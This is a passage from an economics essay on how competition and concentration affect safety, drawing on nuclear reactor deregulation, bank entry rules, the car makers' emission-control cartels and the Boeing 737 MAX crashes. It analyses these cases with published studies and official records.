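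When prices are fixed, competition improves safety only if the people choosing want more of it. New York State also fixed the price of vehicle emissions tests, and competition made inspectors slightly more lenient, because drivers wanted to pass and other people breathed the pollution. Patients and their doctors, by contrast, want treatment to work. In both cases, fixed prices made firms compete harder on whatever their customers valued.

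### American reactors enter the market

American regulators had also set electricity prices, but their method gave utilities little reason to run reactors well. A regulated utility's prices covered its own costs and a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility generated power from more expensive fuel, and the regulator let it raise prices to match. Under the NHS tariff, by contrast, a hospital with unusually high costs had to bear them itself.

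From the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies, which sold the power at market prices. The sales also concentrated the industry. Davis and Wolfram (2011) report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that most companies had owned one or two reactors, but the three largest came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity.

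An outage was now very expensive for the owner. At a price of $60 a megawatt-hour, a plant with two large reactors earns $120,000 an hour and spends about $14,000 of that on fuel. Most of its other costs, such as wages, continue when the reactors stop. A shutdown of both reactors therefore costs the owner about $2.5 million a day in lost profit, before any repairs. A malfunction that leads the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close the plant for three months could cost more than $200 million.

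It was still uncertain whether safety would improve or worsen. An owner that wants to avoid outages has reason to maintain its equipment, but also to postpone repairs that require a shutdown or to keep running when something seems slightly wrong. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales. She used four measures of safety:

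| Measure | What it shows | Change at the sold reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | fewer |
| Fires | fires at the plant | fewer |
| Escalated enforcement | the regulator's more serious actions against a plant | fewer |
| Radiation exposure | the dose that workers receive | lower |

The individual estimates are imprecise because the events are rare, but Hausman found the same pattern with several methods. The improvement is more notable because the sold reactors were also running more, which would normally give more opportunities for something to go wrong. Davis and Wolfram estimate that the reactors' output rose by about 10 percentage points of capacity, mainly because outages became shorter and less frequent.

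An early version of Davis and Wolfram's work includes a similar test using automatic emergency shutdowns, which also became less common after the sales. The estimated decrease is just short of statistical significance at the usual level, but the estimate is precise enough to make an increase of more than 5 per cent unlikely.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence on initiating events and found a much smaller improvement after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The improvement was not statistically significant in data from before 2008, or when they left out 2008 and 2009. This weakens the claim that new incentives made reactors safer, because three-quarters of the sales had happened by 2002. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised. The criticism concerns only one of her four measures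 and challenges the size of the improvement. The evidence that the sales did not make ordinary malfunctions more common is stronger than the evidence that they reduced them.

### Competition, consolidation or a different way of being paid

A sale could change a reactor's safety in several ways at once, because it ended price regulation, replaced the managers and often put the reactor into a larger fleet. A company with ten reactors can keep a permanent team of refuelling specialists and share lessons between plants, while a utility with one reactor may hire contractors to refuel it. Since so many sold reactors joined larger fleets, Hausman's comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

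Davis and Wolfram could partly separate the effect of consolidation on output from that of deregulation, because some reactors joined larger fleets while remaining under price regulation. Each additional reactor under the same operator was associated with an increase in output of about half a percentage point of capacity. Going from no other reactors under the same operator to 16, the most in the data, would add nearly 8 points. But few reactors had an increase that large, and consolidation explains little of the overall gain in output. Nobody has similarly separated the two effects for fires or radiation exposure.

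The word "competition" is slightly misleading here, because owners did not win customers from rivals by running safer reactors. If an owner became more careful, it did so because it kept the revenue from running the plant and lost that revenue when the plant stopped. A regulator can give a monopolist the same incentive to avoid outages by paying it for each unit of electricity it produces. From 1988, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed amount per unit, and the plant's output rose substantially.

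Hausman warns that the incentive would weaken at a plant about to close, since its owner has little future revenue to protect. The incentive also depends on a strict regulator, because a hidden fault that does not stop the reactor costs the owner nothing until somebody finds it. Poor safety puts the owner's revenue at risk because the NRC may close the plant.

The four measures provide little evidence about meltdowns, the danger that most worries people who live near reactors. Hausman assumes that plants with more malfunctions are also more likely to melt down, but a meltdown could have different causes, and the law caps what the owner would have to pay for one. The lack of meltdowns doesn't show that the risk is acceptably low either. If 48 reactors each run for ten years without one, the rule of three shows only that the annual risk is unlikely to exceed about 1 in 160 per reactor, and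 a risk far below that limit would still be unacceptable.

### Operators as hostages of each other

The sold reactors also remained under a second system of inspection, run by the industry itself. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year to inspect one another's plants. The title of Joseph Rees's book about the change that followed, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' discovery that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to care about the worst operator in the industry, even if that operator served a different part of the country.

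The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in detail as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant.

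INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Its president announced every site's grade at a private annual meeting of the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough for a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. The industry's own insurer also charged lower premiums for plants with good grades.

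INPO's most important test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported safety problems from 1984, including workers asleep on duty. The NRC shut the plant down. When its owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it. Several of the company's top executives eventually lost their jobs, a rare case of an industry forcing out a member's leaders over safety.

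American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is uncertain how much INPO contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and for depending on the industry's money. INPO also keeps its grades secret, which may make companies more candid but prevents people who live near a badly run plant from learning that it is badly run.

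Most utilities were regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share methods without helping a competitor. The commission thought the oil industry would find this harder. Oil companies compete with each other, guard their technology and might worry that cooperation would break antitrust law. But INPO kept working after nearly half the reactors entered competitive markets, perhaps because reactor owners all sell the same product and gain little from keeping a safety method secret.

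INPO inspected both the sold and the regulated reactors, so its presence does not undermine Hausman's comparison, but it limits how far her result applies elsewhere. She measured the reform's effect on companies that had strong reasons to avoid outages and whose regulator, insurer and peers were watching for neglect. Without those checks, the same reform might have had a different effect.

### Easier entry and bank failures

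Banking shows more clearly how competition can raise risk. Liberty Street Economics described a nineteenth-century rule that required $50,000 of capital to open a national bank in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a somewhat larger one. Established banks in the smaller towns therefore faced a greater threat from new banks.

Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck published the full study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2022. Banks lent more where it was easier for others to enter, and the local economy grew more as a result because the loans paid for extra farms and workshops. These banks also took more risks and were more likely to fail. Failure rates alone therefore don't show the full effect of competition.

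National banks at the time generally could not open branches, so a town was a fairly natural market. But the country had no central bank to lend to banks in a panic and no federal deposit insurance, so modern banks might respond differently to competition.

Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* had proposed a reason for such a result in 1990. A bank licence is valuable if the law keeps competitors out, and the owners lose it when the bank fails. Suppose a bank can switch to riskier loans that have a 90 per cent chance of adding $4 million to its profit and a 10 per cent chance of bankrupting it. The owners expect to gain $3.6 million and lose a tenth of the licence's value, so they switch if the licence is worth less than $36 million. If new competitors reduce its value from $50 million to $20 million, a bank that would have kept its safer loans switches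 to the riskier ones.

Keeley tried to explain why American bank failures increased in the 1980s, after states and the federal government had relaxed many limits on competition. Deposit insurance made matters worse, because insured customers had no reason to leave a bank that took too many risks. He found that banks with more valuable licences held more capital and paid lower interest to large uninsured depositors, which suggests that these depositors considered those banks safer. However, a licence may be valuable because the bank is well run, so this evidence is weaker than that from the 6,000-person rule.

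John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that Keeley's argument leaves out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges more interest, and a borrower who owes more may take bigger risks. Suppose a business borrows $1,000. A safe plan has a 98 per cent chance of bringing in $1,300, and a risky plan has a 93 per cent chance of bringing in $1,310. If either plan fails, the business earns nothing and repays nothing.

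| Interest rate | Borrower's expected profit, safe plan | Borrower's expected profit, risky plan | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $245 | $242 | 2% |
| 20% | $98 | $102 | 7% |

At 20 per cent interest, the borrower prefers the risky plan even though it is worse on average, because it leaves them more after repaying the loan if it succeeds, and the bank bears much of the loss if it fails. A bank without competitors may still charge 20 per cent, because it can expect to receive $1,116 per loan at that rate, compared with $1,029 at 5 per cent. In this example, competition would lower the interest rate and make the loan safer.

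David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo pointed out in 2010 that a bank charging high interest also earns more from the borrowers who repay and can use that income to absorb its losses, so riskier loans do not always make a bank more likely to fail. In their model, some competition makes bank failure less likely, but a lot of competition can make it more likely.

The results from the 6,000-person rule fit Keeley's argument better. If Boyd and De Nicolò's effect was present in those towns, other effects outweighed it. Rapid lending is another possible explanation. A bank that fears losing business to a newcomer may lend to customers it would once have refused, even if it does not want to gamble.

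### What each reform changed

None of these reforms simply added or removed a competitor, which is what a merger or a ban on mergers would do.

| Reform | What it changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1991 | hospitals had to win contracts, partly on price | buyers still knew little about quality |
| English hospitals, 2006 | patients could choose, and prices became fixed | the number of hospitals, which fell only from 180 to 175 between 2003 and 2007 |
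| American reactors, 1999–2007 | owners lost revenue during outages, and fleets grew | inspections by the NRC and INPO, and the cap on liability |
| Banks in small towns | opening a new bank cost half as much | the rules for established banks |

Both hospital reforms increased competition, yet deaths seem to have moved in opposite directions. The reforms differed in whether hospitals could win business by charging less and in how much their customers knew about the care they gave. The number of hospitals cannot explain the different results. The reactor sales increased concentration and exposure to market prices at the same time, so they cannot support a case for either more or less competition.

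The banking rule comes closest to a test of competition alone, and it showed that competition made banks less careful. But the threat of entry could have made them less careful before any new bank opened. In that case, the number of banks in a town would have understated the competitive pressure on existing banks.

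## Carmakers that agreed to hold back emission controls

When a market has only a few sellers, they can more easily agree on how much safety to provide. Such an agreement might raise safety, but two antitrust cases about car exhaust suggest how it can lower safety when the harm falls mostly on people other than the buyer. In the American case, the carmakers settled without admitting anything. In the European case, three German carmakers acknowledged an agreement, and economists later estimated who had gained and lost from it.

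### The American research agreement

In the early 1950s, researchers found that car exhaust contributed to the smog in Los Angeles, and California officials pressed carmakers to reduce emissions. In 1955 the carmakers signed an agreement to share their technical findings and let one another use their pollution-control patents without payment.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used their cooperation to delay pollution controls since 1953. TIME reported that the suit focused on a device that returns unburned fuel from the crankcase to the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. The companies fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models. The department said they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely said new exhaust controls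 were impossible for all 1966 models, and that the carmakers had introduced them only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

The carmakers replied that this was legitimate cooperation that California officials had urged. In General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which the other defendants also signed, they argued that industry and government had to work together to find a reliable way to measure emissions. They added that pollution controls made a car more expensive and affected its engine without making it easier to sell, so they had no market incentive to compete on them.

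If so, competition alone might have done little to clean up exhaust. But carmakers could still have had a reason to agree to delay, even without demand. Once one company fits a device, regulators know the others could fit it too, so each company benefits if its rivals hold back.

No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The parties then settled the civil suit through a consent decree, a binding court order that both sides accept, and the carmakers admitted no wrongdoing. States and cities wanted an admission that would help their own claims for damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

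The State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reproduces the decree, which barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls, to restrict publicity about their research or to exchange confidential results of applied research. They also could not jointly tell regulators whether they could meet a standard, unless the agency authorised it in writing. A regulator that hears from each company separately is more likely to learn that one of them can comply. The carmakers had to leave the 1955 agreement and license the patents it covered to anyone free of charge, but they could still share basic research and testing methods.

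States and cities also asked the courts to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars at their own expense. Judge Real dismissed these claims in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) because antitrust law exists to protect competition, and the smog came from cars that the companies had competed to sell. He assumed for the sake of argument that the carmakers had agreed to some delay, but the plaintiffs had conceded they would not prove a specific one. The plaintiffs also said the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy". Federal emission standards had also become stricter, so the decree may have contributed little to any improvement in exhaust controls after 1969.

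The bans on sharing confidential research and making joint statements were to last ten years unless the government sought an extension. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed not to renew them. Judge Jesse Curtis (1981) set that agreement aside in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* because the department had skipped the legal procedure, which includes public comment. The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then allowed joint research and statements, but kept for another five years the ban on agreeing to delay or limit pollution controls.

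### Small tanks in German diesel cars

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. Selective catalytic reduction removes much of this pollution by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car that uses too little AdBlue emits more pollution. Carmakers wanted a full tank to last between annual services so that owners would not have to refill it themselves. A cleaner car therefore needed a larger tank, which cost more and took up boot space.

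The European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance between refills from June 2009 to October 2014. The EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the companies could have reduced emissions below the legal limit but colluded to avoid doing so (DW, *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*, 2021).

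In the settlement of July 2021, Volkswagen agreed to pay €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Its immunity saved it about €727 million, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development. BMW maintains in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were well above the agreed sizes.

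On the same day as the European Commission's decision in *Case AT.40178* (2021), its competition department sent a letter listing eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to challenge. The carmakers could develop software together to control AdBlue dosing, standardise the filler neck so that drivers could use any pump or bottle, and set minimum quality requirements for parts. They could also plan a supply network if they shared only anonymous, combined demand figures. In several cases, the department reasoned that the cooperation did not appear to make the cleaning systems less effective, or that each company remained free to do better. It also accepted a common position on future emission laws, as long as the companies did not use it to coordinate what they sold.

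### Why break a rule together?

The Commission's case concerned emission control beyond what the law required, but *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the cars did not meet even the legal limit. From 2014, the EU lowered the limit for new diesel models from 180 to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The cars passed the official laboratory tests, but in road tests of 84 models that used AdBlue, average emissions were three times the limit and about three-quarters of the models exceeded it. The average AdBlue tank held 16 litres, but a car needed about 30 to comply.

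The economists found no evidence that the three companies had explicitly agreed to exceed the limit. However, according to an internal report from 2011, meeting the limit would take 50 per cent more AdBlue. The Commission also had no authority to decide whether the cars complied, because the member states were responsible for enforcing the limit.

A carmaker that breaks the rules by fitting small tanks can win customers from rivals with large ones, but it loses that advantage if its rivals do the same. Alé-Chilet and colleagues prove that an agreement to pollute more can be profitable only if it lowers each participant's expected penalty. This penalty includes fines, legal costs and damage to reputation, weighted by the chance of getting caught. They illustrate the problem with a game between two firms. The table shows one firm's profit.

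| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 4 | 1 |
| Firm cheats | 7 − expected penalty | 5 − expected penalty |

Suppose the expected penalty is 4 whether or not the rival cheats. A firm then earns 3 if it cheats alone and 1 if both cheat, so both do better by complying, which earns each of them 4. If the expected penalty is only 2, each firm cheats without an agreement. But suppose a firm that cheats alone expects a penalty of 4, while two firms that cheat together expect only 0.5 each. Cheating together then earns each firm 4.5, more than complying does, so they have a reason to agree to cheat.

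Sharing the blame can reduce the penalty because customers angry with one company have fewer untainted rivals to switch to. In the economists' simulations, a joint scandal did less damage to each company's profits than a scandal of its own would have, by 22 per cent for Daimler, 26 per cent for BMW and 43 per cent for Volkswagen. Governments may also hesitate to punish a whole industry, and carmaking employs 11 per cent of German manufacturing workers.

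Breaking the rules together also discourages companies from reporting one another, because they would risk exposing themselves. This could have mattered a good deal to the German companies, since 25 to 47 per cent of the profit one of them would have gained by cheating alone would have come from the other two.

Finally, similar products attract less suspicion. Regulators could not easily tell how much AdBlue a car needed, but they could compare cars, and one company's unusually small tanks would have stood out. With only one cartel to study, the economists cannot say how much each of these effects contributed.

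### Estimating the penalty and the harm

A company's expected penalty can't be observed directly, so Alé-Chilet and colleagues inferred from the companies' choices how much it fell. They used sales, prices and features of cars in seven European countries from 2007 to 2018 to estimate how buyers choose between cars and what each car costs to make. Each extra litre of AdBlue tank capacity cost about €42, and the average buyer would have paid €231 to avoid losing boot space to a tank large enough to comply. With these estimates, they could calculate each company's profit for any combination of tank sizes.

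Each company joined the agreement, so it must have expected to do at least as well as it would have done on its own. One of its options on its own was to fit small tanks while its rivals did not. Joining must therefore have been at least as attractive as cheating alone:

profit together − penalty together ≥ profit alone − penalty alone.

Rearranging this gives

penalty alone − penalty together ≥ profit alone − profit together.

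The right-hand side contains only profits, which the model can estimate. Summing it over the three companies shows that acting together reduced their expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows what size tanks the three carmakers would have fitted without the agreement. For the low end, the economists assume that the three would have matched other carmakers, most of whose cars also failed to comply. For the high end, they assume that the whole industry would have complied. The high end also depends on an estimate of how much a larger tank reduced a company's expected penalty, which they based on the choices of carmakers outside the cartel.

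The same two cases give the range for the cartel's effect on society, in billions of euros:

| Group | Compared with matching other carmakers | Compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| The three companies' profits | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| Other carmakers' profits | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Car buyers | +0.52 | +1.97 |
| People's health | −2.18 | −7.89 |
| Total | −1.57 | −5.57 |

Car buyers gained more than the cartel did. Their cars had more boot space and cost less to make, a benefit worth up to €332 for each diesel car with an AdBlue tank. Buyers therefore had less reason to complain than customers of a cartel that raises prices. The study found no clear evidence that they would pay for a larger tank, and most probably did not know its size. The extra pollution harmed people whether or not they had bought a diesel. Other carmakers lost sales to the cartel's roomier cars, though in the full-compliance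 comparison they recovered most of that loss by fitting small tanks as well.

The conclusion that society lost does not depend on putting an exact value on health. The harm would have to be about 70 per cent smaller than estimated for the benefits to outweigh it, and the estimate excludes ozone damage and crop damage.

The fines exceeded the three companies' gains of €200 million to €410 million, but a company deciding whether to join a cartel also considers how likely it is to get caught. Had the three foreseen a combined fine of €875 million, it would have outweighed their gain only if they put the chance of paying it above 23 per cent for a gain of €200 million, or 47 per cent for a gain of €410 million. They apparently thought the risk was small, since they kept written records of their coordination.

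### When coordination raises safety

The three carmakers could have used the same power to make their cars cleaner. A company that fits a large tank alone may lose customers who want boot space, but it need not worry about this if its closest rivals fit large tanks too. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, the direction of an agreement depends on how one company's further pollution cuts affect its rivals. The rivals gain customers but may also face higher expected penalties, because they look worse in comparison. The companies have reason to agree on cleaner cars if the gain in customers matters more to the rivals, and on dirtier cars if the penalties matter more.

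Better monitoring can therefore change what firms want to agree on. If a regulator can measure each car's emissions directly, a company's rivals' pollution does not shield it from blame. The EU began introducing more realistic tests in 2017. Under the new tests, the three companies used more AdBlue, and their cars' average on-road emissions fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times. The number of carmakers had not fallen. Volkswagen's American scandal over software that cheated emission tests had also increased the pressure on the companies. The economists suggest fining each company more when more companies break a rule together, so that they cannot dilute the blame.

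Whether companies cooperate to improve safety also depends on whether the danger would cost them money. American reactor operators inspected one another strictly because an accident at one plant could have hurt them all, and AI developers might cooperate on safety for the same reason if they expected one company's disaster to bring restrictions on everyone. Smog did not threaten carmakers in this way unless regulators acted, and preventing it made their cars more expensive or less roomy.

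The cartel did not need to control the whole market; its members earned about half of the industry's sales revenue, and 21 other carmakers stayed outside. If the three members had merged instead, they could have chosen the same small tanks without making an agreement that the Commission could punish, and regulators would have had fewer independent companies to compare.

We cannot tell from these two cases how often coordination makes products less safe, because researchers can study only agreements that are discovered or reported. According to Alé-Chilet and colleagues, Daimler and Volkswagen reported their agreement when the inquiry into Volkswagen's American scandal was already likely to expose it. Carmakers that left fewer records may have escaped notice, and an agreement to make cars cleaner would have given the authorities less reason to investigate.

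## The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. In 2018 Boeing delivered 806 aircraft and Airbus delivered 800, which made the market a nearly equal duopoly with an HHI of about 5,000. Between October 2018 and March 2019, two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Competition with Airbus may have caused the disaster by making Boeing hurry, or airlines may have had too few alternatives to pressure Boeing into being careful.

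The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the main facts come from Boeing's own emails and test records, which are harder to dispute than the staff's judgements.

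### Why Boeing updated an old aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He thought Boeing would probably build an entirely new small aircraft by about the end of the decade.

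American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011 its chief executive told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. Boeing then offered a 737 with new engines. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them the model that became the MAX. Boeing launched the MAX in August with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines. An industry analyst estimated that fitting new engines to the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion to develop a new aircraft.

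### A system that pilots did not know about

The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when the nose seemed too high. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

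Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, required such training. Southwest later had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

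This aim influenced the design. In 2013, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training. That June, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

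Boeing already had evidence that a malfunction could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more control over the aircraft at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

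### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after it left Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots struggled against it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people.

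Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished sensor the day before, and it gave false readings on the next flight. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use, but the captain did not record this for the next crew. Inexperience is a less convincing explanation, because the captains of both crashed aircraft had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

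After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. An FAA analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

People have offered four main explanations for the disaster, which lead to different expectations about Boeing and about Airbus:

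| Explanation | What to expect of Boeing | What to expect of Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | shortcuts that saved time or won orders | similar shortcuts, since it faced the same competition |
| Too little rivalry | few lost customers after a disaster | similar neglect, since its customers had no more choice |
| A focus on shareholders after a merger | failures in several of its aircraft | no similar pattern |
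| Delegated certification | hazards that Boeing knew about and the FAA did not | fewer failures if its regulator delegated less |

### Pressure from Airbus

Competition led Boeing to launch the MAX, since the company changed its plans within months of learning that it might lose American Airlines' business. The pressure continued during development. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing reduced costs by cutting 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics.

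However, haste does not fully explain the flaw in MCAS. Boeing took five and a half years to get the MAX from launch to certification, and the aircraft already had a second sensor. Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training better explains why it told pilots so little. That aim also came from competition, because an aircraft that needed less training was easier to sell. Airlines could calculate their training savings but could not easily see the hazard in the software.

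Boeing also had reasons to hurry besides competing with Airbus for orders. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality. When Pierson later said that the military would halt production over such problems, the programme head allegedly replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". By then Boeing had sold thousands of MAX aircraft and wanted to deliver them. A monopolist with as many orders would also have wanted to deliver quickly to get paid.

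Airbus and Boeing competed for the same customers, yet the A320neo had flown for three years without a fatal crash when regulators grounded the MAX. Rivalry alone was therefore not enough to cause such a disaster. But Airbus had moved first, so Boeing had to catch up. Airbus's engineering problem was also easier, because the A320 stands higher off the ground and has more room for large engines under its wings.

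It is also uncertain whether Boeing would have made a safer aircraft without competition from Airbus. It might have developed the new aircraft Albaugh described or kept selling the old 737. A new design can also have serious faults. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, an entirely new aircraft, in January 2013 after two battery fires.

### Airlines with nowhere else to go

When the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for it. Moody's later estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each plane, which would make those orders worth $43 billion to $54 billion in profit. According to Klein and Leffler's theory of reputation, that much future profit should make a company careful, but only if it would lose its customers after selling them an unsafe product.

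American had shown in 2011 that an airline could turn to Airbus when planning its future fleet. Switching is much harder after an airline discovers a fault in aircraft it has already bought or ordered. Airbus had a waiting list of several years. Southwest flew only 737s, so switching would also have meant retraining its pilots and mechanics.

Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863. Even if the MAX's grounding caused all of Airbus's increase, it made up for only about 15 per cent of the deliveries Boeing lost. Airbus could not expand quickly because its suppliers were already struggling to provide enough engines and other parts. It also had little reason to cut prices when it could sell every aircraft it built.

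Some customers even placed new orders. In June 2019, while the MAX was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but by then the pandemic had stopped most air travel, and the long delay let many buyers cancel without penalty. United Airlines ordered another 200 in 2021. By November 2025 Boeing had about 4,774 unfilled 737 orders, according to Air Data News' *Boeing aims to raise 737 production rate to 47 jets per month*. At 47 a month, Boeing would need more than eight years to build them all.

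Investors also showed little concern after the first crash.

| Date | Boeing's share price |
|---|---|
| 8 October 2018, three weeks before the first crash | $383 |
| 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash | $440 |
| 2 December 2019, during the grounding | $355 |
| 1 May 2020, during the pandemic | $133 |

Boeing's shares rose 15 per cent between the first two dates. By December 2019 they were 19 per cent below their March price. The House committee attributes most of the fall after that to the pandemic.

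By January 2020, Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, far more than the $7 billion it might have saved by updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Much of this cost came from compensating airlines and disrupting production after regulators grounded the MAX, and much less came from airlines switching to other manufacturers.

The lack of alternatives explains customers' mild reaction better than it explains the original flaw. It could have caused the flaw only if Boeing's staff had expected that reaction when they designed MCAS, but the emails and minutes that the committee quotes are mainly about costs, schedules and training. Airbus's customers had about as few alternatives, but Airbus did not have a similar disaster.

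### The merger and the shareholders

Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president. He later said he had meant to change Boeing's culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the committee that costs and schedules gradually came to matter more than engineering.

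Between 2013 and 2019, Boeing spent $17.4 billion on dividends and $43.1 billion on share buybacks. The total is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft, so Boeing could have afforded more testing. However, it had decided to update the 737 before spending this money.

If Boeing's culture was to blame, its other aircraft should have had similar problems, and the 787 did. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions about the 787 batteries that caught fire. Airbus's better record also fits this explanation. But the employees who contacted the committee may not have been typical. Boeing had also lost more than $26 billion producing the 787 by early 2015, which increased the pressure to make the MAX profitable.

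The merger also left the United States with one maker of large airliners instead of two. American competition authorities allowed it because they thought McDonnell Douglas was no longer a significant competitor for airline orders. The merger may therefore have changed Boeing's management more than it changed the competition Boeing faced.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check on its behalf whether the company's designs meet FAA rules. They have a conflict of interest like that of New York's emissions inspectors, except that their employer also makes the product. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it.

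One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A representative raised concerns again after a test flight in 2016, but colleagues dismissed the concerns and the FAA did not hear about them. At least four representatives knew how slowly the test pilot had responded in 2012, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

In August 2017 Boeing found that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect.

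More independent inspectors might have discovered these problems, but they might still have approved the MAX. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA concluded that Boeing had complied with FAA regulations. FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

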